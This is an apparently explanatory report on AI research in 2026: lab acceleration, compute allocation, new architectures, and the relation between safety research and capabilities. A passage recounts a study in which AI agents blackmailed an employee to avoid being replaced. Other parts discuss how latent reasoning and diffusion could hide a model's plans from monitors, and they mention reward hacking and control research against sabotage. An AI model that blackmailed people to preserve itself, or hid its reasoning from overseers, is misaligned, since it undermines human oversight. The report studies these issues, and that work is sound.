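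The same disagreement affects explanations of Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share below half. He assumes that progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labor alone multiplies progress by 1.46, while doubling both doubles it. He argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that some of the acceleration is due to that added compute.

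AI assistance also affects only part of the work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is one part of research labor, research also needs compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger runs and more data.

nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), noting that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have helped much. OpenAI had just introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could come from making the same change later. If so, its pace might not keep rising as its agents improve.

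### Splitting a budget between large runs and exploration

Ho's estimates can be used to calculate roughly what a lab would gain by moving compute from exploration to its final run. If a lab that uses 10% of its R&D compute for final runs, about OpenAI's share in 2024, raised this to 20%, its final run would double in size. That would add 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units of capability, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

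Compute for everything else falls from 90% to 80%, a cut of one-ninth. If better methods normally add 0.3 units a year and the lab's progress on them falls by the same fraction, it loses about 0.033 units a year. The lab stays ahead for about three and a half years, after which the total lost progress exceeds the gain from the larger run. If experiments have diminishing returns, the lab stays ahead for longer.

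On these numbers, a lab that cared only about its next few models would make its final runs larger than OpenAI did in 2024, though there are good reasons not to. A larger model usually costs more to run for every customer, and a longer training run delays the release. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept GPT-5 small partly because it lacked the time, data and experimental compute to use the new reinforcement learning methods on a larger model. Some of the 90% also goes to work that the final run depends on, such as generating training data. The estimates are also uncertain, and a somewhat different k would change the answer considerably.

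A lab that wants methods that work at the frontier has to spend part of its exploration budget on fairly large experiments. Thousands of tiny runs would be good for finding small improvements, but they could easily miss something like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. A sensible lab would test many ideas in small runs, then give much larger runs to the few that improve fastest with scale, including some that still perform slightly worse than existing methods.

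AI systems capable of doing research would make ideas more plentiful and leave compute scarce. If compute and researchers can't substitute for each other, a lab should then move more of its chips from final training runs to experiments, because it would have far more ideas worth testing. If they can, the AI systems could rely on small, well-chosen experiments and leave more chips for the final run. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support opposite choices. Labs could help show which is right by publishing how their research compute and number of large experiments have changed from year to year.

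## Which new architectures labs test and adopt

Most of the architecture ideas used in the largest published models keep the transformer's stack of layers and replace one part with something that uses fewer computing resources. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Some researchers want to replace the transformer itself, or stop training models to predict the next token, but they have tested their designs only at smaller sizes.

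### Mixture of experts

A bigger model usually predicts text better but needs more computation for every token. A mixture of experts limits the extra computation by using only some of the model's parameters for each token. In the second step of each layer, an ordinary "dense" transformer runs every token through the same network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router computes a score for each expert from the list of numbers that represents the token. The layer runs the token through the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs.

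Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes as Kimi (2026), released Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the largest open-weight mixture-of-experts model. In nearly every layer, a router sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, and two additional experts process every token. According to Kimi's model card, 104 billion parameters are active, meaning they are used to process any one token. The table compares K3 with the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

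| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6.0% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 4.3% |

Training compute depends mainly on the number of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or roughly 10^25, operations. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 33 times as many, but it would probably also perform better, so the saving at equal performance is smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, a 2023 model with 47 billion parameters that roughly matched Meta's dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Mixtral used only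 13 billion parameters for each token, and so less than a fifth of the computation, though it came out a few months later and may have had better training data.

Using only some experts for each token doesn't reduce the memory a model needs, because the router might choose any expert for the next token. At 4 bits per parameter, K3's parameters alone take up about 1.4 trillion bytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 connected chips.

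Developers also have to keep the router from sending most tokens to a few experts, since the others would get little training and their chips would sit idle. MiniMax adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score to spread tokens more evenly. It also found that many small experts work better than a few large ones. In an experiment with 2 billion active parameters, replacing 32 experts, two of them active, with 128 smaller ones, eight of them active, raised the score on a mathematics test from 19.6 to 24.1 but barely changed the score on a general knowledge test.

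Mixtures of experts may become less attractive if labs run short of new text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that they overfit more than dense models when developers repeat training data, learning particular passages at the expense of general patterns. The largest models it tested had about 1 billion active parameters, so the effect could differ in frontier models. The design is standard for now, and ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* reports that every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 was a mixture-of-experts transformer.

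### Cheaper attention

In a full-attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The model compares a new token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights, and takes a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values. It stores the keys and values in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them.

The computation in attention that grows with the length of the context (the text the model can draw on) matters little for short texts. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) gives a full-attention layer's multiplications per token as about 4d² + 2Td, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token and T is the number of tokens in the context. If d is 4,096, the part that grows with T is 11% of the total at 1,000 tokens and 99% at a million. Coding agents may read hundreds of thousands of tokens of files and error messages, so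 they have made attention that needs less computation much more valuable.

The table shows what happens in a single layer when a text doubles in length.

| Type of layer | Work for 100,000 tokens | Work for 200,000 tokens | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 5 billion comparisons | 20 billion comparisons | Doubles |
| Sliding window of 128 tokens | 12.8 million comparisons | 25.6 million comparisons | Stays the same |
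| Linear attention | 100,000 updates | 200,000 updates | Stays the same |

In sparse attention, the model skips most of the comparisons between tokens. The simplest kind is a sliding window, where each token can draw only on the few before it. DeepSeek-V4 uses a sliding window in its attention layers but adds two ways of reaching further back. In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the keys and values of several tokens into one entry, scores the entries with a small network that needs little compute, and attends only to those with the highest scores. In heavily compressed attention, it merges many more tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries.

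Lockwood, in *deepseek v4 pro*, lists the settings for the model's two kinds of attention. Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry, so with a million tokens it scores 250,000 entries and uses the best 1,024. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens and uses all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model did.

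DeepSeek's next model reduced the cache again. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several of its layers share cached entries and store them at low precision, so the main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token, so its cache for a million tokens would fill the memory of five H100 chips.

The model also uses 16 billion parameters per token when it writes but only 8 billion when it reads a prompt, which suits agents that read far more than they write. V4.1-Flash has a third as many parameters as V4-Pro but performs about as well before fine-tuning. DeepSeek attributes part of this improvement to better training data rather than the new architecture.

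Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of numbers of fixed size, called the state. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains the version that K3 also uses, Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer looks up the value that the state currently gives for the token's key, subtracts it from the new value, and writes part of the difference back. In symbols, leaving out a step that lets old information fade:

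new S = S + η(v − Sk)kᵀ

S is the state, k and v are the token's key and value, and η sets how much of the difference between v and what the state returns for k to write to the state. If the state returns 3 for a key of length 1, the new value is 5 and η is 0.5, the updated state returns 4 for that key. One update takes as much computation as a few hundred comparisons, but a long text needs so few updates that the layer still uses far less computation than full attention.

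State-space models such as Mamba-2 have different mathematical origins but also carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. All these designs have trouble with exact recall, because a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a very long text. A model given 10,000 part numbers would probably fail to reproduce some of them.

Developers therefore build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. K3 has 69 layers of linear attention and 24 of full attention. According to *M²RNN* (2026), production models commonly use one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers, which carry a state. A hybrid's full-attention layers still need four times as much computation when the text doubles in length. But if three layers in four are linear, the hybrid can read 200,000 tokens with about the same amount of computation for attention as a full-attention model reading 100,000.

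### Evidence for and against hybrids

MiniMax tried hybrids and gave them up. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, mixed linear and full attention and seemed to match full attention on standard tests. At larger scale, it turned out to be clearly worse at problems that require several steps of reasoning. This is the danger of extrapolating from small tests. When MiniMax built M2, it experimented with replacing some of the full attention with sliding windows:

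| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Fixing real software bugs, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Following instructions, after fine-tuning | 23.1 | 27.2 |

MiniMax chose full attention for every layer of M2. In its tests, sliding windows did little harm on short texts but a lot on long ones, which are the reason for using them. MiniMax made the sliding-window versions by continuing to train existing models, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The company also said it had found no efficient variant that reliably matched full attention in production, and that software for the alternatives was less mature.

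Kimi K3's scores show that a model can rely mainly on linear attention and come close to the frontier. K3 scored 74.7 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, against 73.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the general index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 57.1, behind Fable 5 at 59.9 and Sol at 58.9, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot estimates that K3's new architecture, data and training methods together make it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of linear attention.

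MiniMax and Moonshot may both have been right about the models they had, because linear attention improved in the meantime. In AliceAI's tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet, an earlier form of linear attention, with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

### Why closed labs' designs are mostly unknown

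A developer that releases a model's parameters also reveals most of its architecture, because the files must record the number, size and type of layers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models without releasing the parameters. boringbot's *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive* finds no equivalent of DeepSeek's technical report for closed models.

Labs have a good commercial reason to keep new architectures secret. A new attention layer may take a year and thousands of chips to develop, but a competitor can copy it from a few pages of equations. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes how Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published architecture within months, and how Z.ai later used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5.

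Google has disclosed a little more, describing several Gemini models as mixture-of-experts transformers. It also publishes the parameters of its smaller Gemma models. *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* (bayesiansapien, 2026) notes that Gemma 4 includes a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active. Gemini could still use a kind of attention that Gemma doesn't.

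K3's results suggest that more compute and better data could explain the closed labs' lead of less than three points without a secret architecture, though they don't rule one out. OpenAI is at least funding a search for new architectures. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper and a leader of Gemini, to head its architecture research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Less than two years earlier, Google had spent $2.7 billion on a deal to bring him and his team back.

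### Text diffusion

Most language models write one token at a time, with a complete pass through the network for each. Text diffusion models fill in many tokens in each pass. Researchers train one by hiding a random share of the tokens in a passage and having the network predict them all. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks, predicts every token, keeps the most probable predictions, and repeats the process for the remaining blanks. If it keeps 8 tokens each time, it can write 256 tokens in 32 passes instead of 256. Each pass covers the whole row, so the total computation may not fall, but the answer can arrive sooner because chips handle this parallel work well.

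In another version, uniform diffusion, the model starts with random tokens instead of blanks and can keep changing any of them. A diffusion model usually still uses a transformer but replaces the left-to-right procedure for writing. Linear attention, by contrast, changes the network's layers.

The compute needed for training has held diffusion back. An early estimate was that diffusion language models need 16 times as much pretraining compute as autoregressive ones, and researchers returned to the question as recently as October 2026 in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that, for a given amount of compute, uniform diffusion works best with more parameters and less data than the version that starts with blanks. That would suit a lab with plenty of chips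 but not enough text. However, the largest run in the study used 10^22 operations, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro took.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, built the largest diffusion model among the published examples here, with 100 billion parameters (Bie, Cao and colleagues, *LLaDA2.0*, 2025). Google has released an open diffusion model, described in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). No frontier lab has said that its flagship model uses diffusion.

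### Memory and continual learning

Continual learning is meant to let a model retain new information after its initial training without losing what it already knew. A standard model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so it can use what a user tells it only while the words are still in its context. If the lab retrains the model on new material, the training can overwrite older knowledge.

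Google's Titans design, introduced around the end of 2024, includes a memory that keeps training while the model is in use. As each token arrives, the memory predicts the value paired with the token's key. An algorithm adjusts the memory's parameters to reduce the error, so surprising information changes them most. *Federated Nested Learning* (2026) shows that, if the memory is a simple table, one such training step gives exactly the update used in linear attention. Linear attention is therefore a basic form of learning during use, though the model normally discards what it learned when the conversation ends.

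*Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, extends the idea to parts of a model that learn at different speeds. One block of memory might update every 16 tokens, another every few thousand, and another every million. The fast blocks can adapt to the current conversation while the slow ones keep knowledge that stays useful longer. Google's Hope architecture combines these blocks with a version of Titans that also adjusts its own learning rule, including how fast it learns and how much it retains. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts Hope for images.

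The language models that Google's researchers trained from scratch to compare Hope with other designs had at most about 1.3 billion parameters. Google hasn't said that any Gemini model uses Titans or Hope. Continual learning is also awkward to sell, because if a model learned separately from each of a million customers, the company would have to store a million sets of changes and keep each customer's secrets from the others.

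DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large released model, uses a simpler kind of memory. Its Engram module adds 196 billion parameters, from which the model looks up a small number of entries for each token. This lets the model store more knowledge with little extra computation, but Engram doesn't learn anything new after training.

### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, often in response to an action. A robot with a good world model could simulate several ways of grasping a cup before moving its arm.

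Researchers disagree about what a world model should predict. Generative world models predict the next images in detail. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft by practicing inside a simulation it had built from recordings of people playing. Yann LeCun thinks that predicting images wastes effort on unpredictable and unimportant details, such as exactly how every leaf on a tree moves. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report on a talk he gave in 2026, quotes him calling pixel prediction a false problem.

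His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each image into a compact list of numbers, and a second network predicts the list for the next image from the current list and the chosen action. To plan, the system tries many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same list, so designers have to add a rule that keeps the lists varied.

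*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a large improvement on earlier JEPAs. The success rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and planning was about 32 times as fast. It still failed at more than half of the long tasks. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), one of the larger published tests of JEPAs, has about 1.2 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video.

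After leaving Meta, LeCun started AMI Labs to develop world models. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It mainly rejects next-token prediction, since the encoders and predictors in a JEPA are often transformers. Another startup, Accelerated Understanding, doesn't use transformers at all. Its model predicts physical processes with neural operators, networks that learn how quantities such as heat or pressure change across space and time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model can process 5 trillion units of data in one prompt. The company plans to sell the system for work such as chip design, where it wouldn't compete with chatbots.

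### Whether human-level AI needs a new architecture

LeCun calls large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report from a July conference. He argues that text only describes the world, and that an agent must learn by observation to predict the consequences of its actions before it can act sensibly. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave plausible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, as if it had learned common sequences of turns without learning the map. This is a real weakness, but the model had seen only taxi directions, so the experiment is weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

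Other critics object to how transformers remember. 虎嗅网's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) describes a paper linked to Google DeepMind which argues that transformers are poor at tracking a changing situation. In this view, the model has to search a long context repeatedly, like a pile of old notes, whereas a person updates a single picture of the situation. Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI after failing to get more resources for continual learning, once thought that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last step needed for AGI. By August 2026 he had concluded that it hadn't led to AGI and was working on next-generation architectures, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026).

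Greg Brockman is betting that OpenAI's present kind of language model is enough. The best support for his view is how much models have improved with much the same basic design. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* points out that GPT-2, from 2019, is similar in structure to the leading open models of 2024 and 2025. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, but in Moonshot's tests, Kimi K3 worked alone for 48 hours to design a small chip that met its speed target in simulation. It also took about two hours to reproduce an astrophysics result that Moonshot says would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Sceptics have to explain why a design they consider fundamentally flawed keeps improving on long, complicated tasks.

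They can answer that these tasks all take place on a computer. A model that does every office job but can't learn to fold laundry would meet some definitions of AGI but not others. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that world models are a sure solution either. According to 蒋's article, she thinks researchers don't yet know what a world model should represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence.

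The two sides have also had very different resources. Everything AMI Labs has raised would cover about ten days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. The strong results of transformers are partly due to the money spent on them, so the weak results of alternatives so far are poor evidence that they would fail at full scale.

On the evidence up to late 2026, transformers with more efficient attention will probably be enough for most work done on a computer. The case for a new architecture is stronger in robotics and in jobs where a model would have to learn from its own experience for months. A lab that wants models for both kinds of work has reason to divide its research, and Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind gives half of its effort to innovation. Labs might also move away from transformers gradually. K3 already uses something other than full attention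 in about three-quarters of its layers, and a few more changes of that size could produce a model that people would no longer call a transformer.

### How a new design affects safety work

Interpretability researchers can study full attention fairly directly because the model computes a separate weight for every earlier token. If it answers a question about a contract, they can see which clauses got the most weight, although a high weight doesn't prove that a clause determined the answer. A linear-attention layer blends all the earlier tokens into one state, so researchers have to work out what information the state contains before they can trace that information to particular tokens.

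They have started to do this for hybrids. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers help build the query, which determines what the model looks for, and the full-attention layers use it to do the lookup. A researcher who examined only the full-attention layers would see what the model retrieved but could miss why. The explanation worked for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, so tools built for one kind of linear layer may carry over to another. In larger models, though, the computation was spread over several groups of layers, which makes it harder to trace.

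Other internal patterns depend on the architecture too. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies the few numbers inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. It compares five kinds of linear attention while varying how many layers use full attention, and reports that these numbers spike just before the full-attention layers and plateau in between. A monitoring tool that treats such spikes as warning signs in ordinary transformers could raise false alarms in hybrids.

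A new architecture can help safety research too. *Mixture of Wide Experts* proposes a design meant to make a network's individual numbers easier to interpret. In a 10-layer pilot, the network became more interpretable before its loss matched an ordinary transformer's. A lab is unlikely to adopt an interpretable design that performs worse, so closing that gap matters as much as interpretability.

The biggest concern is reasoning that never appears as text. A latent-reasoning model feeds the list of numbers from one step directly into the next instead of writing out its steps. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviews the head of Pathway, a company developing such models.

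Passing a model's whole internal list of numbers to the next step, instead of only the chosen token, is attractive because the model would lose much less information. According to its model card, K3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 160,000, so a token can carry at most about 17 bits. Its internal list for each token has 7,168 numbers, which could hold almost 115,000 bits at 16 bits each. But if a model passed on the list instead of text, a monitor would have nothing to read. Written reasoning is already an incomplete record, because transformers also pass information forward through the KV cache and a model can write misleading steps, but it is still one of the easiest ways to find out what a model is planning.

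Most of the changes that labs have adopted don't affect the safeguard of written reasoning. K3 writes out its reasoning like any other reasoning model, even though most of its attention is linear. Text diffusion would complicate this safeguard, since a model that fills in tokens in any order could write its answer first and add the reasoning afterward. Continual learning would weaken testing before release. If a model keeps changing with each customer's data, a lab that tested it in March can't be sure that the version a customer has in June would still pass.

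More efficient attention could make monitoring better. A monitor that checks an agent's work reads far more than it writes, perhaps a million tokens of logs for a one-line verdict. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is well suited to that job because it halves its active parameters when reading. A lab could use the saved compute to check every session in full instead of checking only a sample.

Labs could find out early which safety tools a new architecture breaks. They already train small models at several sizes before adopting a new layer, and they could test their interpretability tools and monitors on those models for little extra compute. If a tool stopped working, the safety team would have months to rebuild it before the final training run.

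## Whether safety research needs frontier models and whether it speeds them up

A lab can use small models to check whether a new architecture breaks its safety tools. If labs can also do most other safety research on small or old models, that research is a weaker reason to build frontier ones. Some critics also argue that safety research brings more powerful models sooner. The two criticisms are independent, because a safety method developed on an old model could still speed up work on the next one.

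### Two hypotheses about frontier models

A 2026 analysis posted on LessWrong compared two hypotheses with the published research. The first, which is close to Anthropic's view, is that safety advances depend on frontier capabilities. If so, safety results should follow soon after new capabilities and come mostly from frontier labs using closed models. The second is that researchers can make most safety advances with theory, older models and open weights. If so, results should follow new capabilities after long and irregular delays. Universities and nonprofits should produce many of them, including important discoveries made on models years behind the frontier.

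The analysis used an OpenAI model to classify 521 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 by how much their central results depended on access to frontier models. The model could classify 477 of them.

| Group | Needed no model, or only non-frontier ones | Stronger models helped but weren't essential | Needed frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most-cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
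| With authors at frontier labs | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Other known affiliations | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

The answer varied a lot by subject. All 43 papers on theory and 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability fell in the first column. Papers on testing models relied much more on strong models. The share that needed frontier models was largest, at 8.9%, in research on controlling and monitoring untrusted models. That makes sense, because a system for catching sabotage is hard to test with a model too weak to attempt any.

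The 2.7% is probably too low. The classifier put a paper in the last column only if it contained evidence that weaker models wouldn't do, and many researchers have no reason to collect such evidence. People without access to a frontier model also choose questions they can answer without one, and nobody outside the labs can count what the labs haven't published. But the true figure would have to be many times higher to support the first hypothesis. When the author rewrote the instructions to favor that hypothesis, the classifier still put only 5% of a 100-paper sample in the last column. The boundary between the first two columns is less certain. The author classified ten papers by hand and disagreed with the classifier on five, always by one step on a four-step scale.

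### Findings made on old and new models

The analysis didn't measure how long safety research lags behind new capabilities, but some individual cases give an idea.

Several findings fit the second hypothesis. In 2022, university researchers formally defined reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Their main results were proofs and needed no AI model. In 2024, MIT researchers demonstrated a way to train models to resist unforeseen attacks, using a small Llama 2 model from 2023 and two even older networks.

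OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, fits the first. OpenAI trained a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. This required a model that reasoned well, and OpenAI used its new o1. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, an open model of similar ability. By March 2025, a group at Georgia Tech had published experiments on the safety training of open reasoning models, so outsiders were a few months behind.

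Anthropic's 2025 study of blackmail is harder to classify. In a fictional scenario, models acting as agents learned that a company planned to replace them, and they could use an employee's secret to prevent it. Anthropic tested its newest model, Claude Opus 4, but R1 also blackmailed the employee in 79% of trials. The LessWrong analysis therefore counted the finding as one that didn't need a frontier model. But R1 was only about five months old, and researchers could hardly have run the experiment on 2020 models.

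Debate, one of Anthropic's examples of a method that works only on large models, supports the first hypothesis better. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2018. Paul Christiano, who led some of the lab's early alignment research, expected debate and related methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He later wrote that he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

Safety research often needs models above some level of ability, but it seldom needs the newest ones. A frontier lab's main advantage is that it can start the research earlier, usually by months. Those months matter if the lab is about to release the model to millions of people, but much less if it is willing to wait. Dangerous-capability testing is an exception because a lab has to test its newest model. But it has to do so only because it built that model, so the need for testing isn't a reason to build it.

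### Learning from human feedback

The main historical case of safety research that may have sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the central part of instruction training. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI's alignment team later applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune the model. They also ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts.

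In one example, the team asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, while RLHF for the largest InstructGPT took 60, or 1.6% as much. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more alignment work was a better investment than larger models, at least for OpenAI's customers' tasks.

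That is a commercial argument as much as a safety one. RLHF did make InstructGPT safer in some ways. On tasks such as summarizing a text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did, probably because it was better at following instructions.

The small model was much better than GPT-3 at using its knowledge to answer a request, which matters a great deal to people who pay for a model. It had no more knowledge than GPT-3 and was no better at reasoning.

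### What safety training costs

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some things, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, or a safety tax if it comes from training a model to avoid harm. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as:

tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

J is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, and θ₀ and θ are its parameters before and after safety training. If performance stays the same or improves, there is no tax.

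OpenAI reduced the tax by changing what the training rewarded:

objective = reward − β × drift + γ × log-probability of pretraining text

Drift measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β and γ set the weight of each term. Raising β limited drift, but it sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored the lost reading scores. Adding the last term, which had the model predict some ordinary text during RLHF, worked better. It made the drop in scores smaller on every test without making contractors like the answers less, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

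In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) at Georgia Tech measured a much larger tax. They fine-tuned an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, trying both short refusals and refusals that followed a long chain of reasoning.

| Model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
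| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model trained on refusals with reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe but worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The longer ones lowered its reasoning score by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. Reasoning training had also made the model less safe, more than tripling the share of harmful answers.

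Results on two other models were less consistent. Training on the longer refusals lowered the science test score of a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 by only 1 point, perhaps because a related model had written the training examples. The third model lost 8 points and became no safer.

These experiments probably overstate what a frontier lab would lose. Huang and colleagues trained on refusals alone, without mixing in reasoning problems as OpenAI had mixed in ordinary text. Each run took less than two chip-hours. Their measure of harm was also broad, and their examples of harmful questions include a request for a Spanish swear word.

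Later researchers have tried to reduce the tax by making the training examples more like the model's own writing. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples, while *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites examples from other sources to suit the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds artificial text to the pretraining data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

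The same alignment method can affect two models very differently. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Llama model of about the same size more truthful, but it lowered the Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 82.2 to 65.5. The Llama model's score fell only from 57.0 to 54.7, and its general knowledge score barely changed.

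The alignment tax can also be a refusal to answer instead of a loss of ability. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural knowledge and found that alignment training made many of them refuse sensitive questions more often. The answers they gave were no less accurate, and the tax didn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The second view fits these results better, since the tax ranged from almost nothing to half of a model's reasoning score. But all the recent measurements come from open models, most of them small. The frontier labs know how safety training affects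 their own models' performance but rarely disclose it.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

If safety training can make a model more useful, capability training might also raise its safety scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and medical knowledge. They combined the results using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

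They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
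| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to get around its restrictions | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

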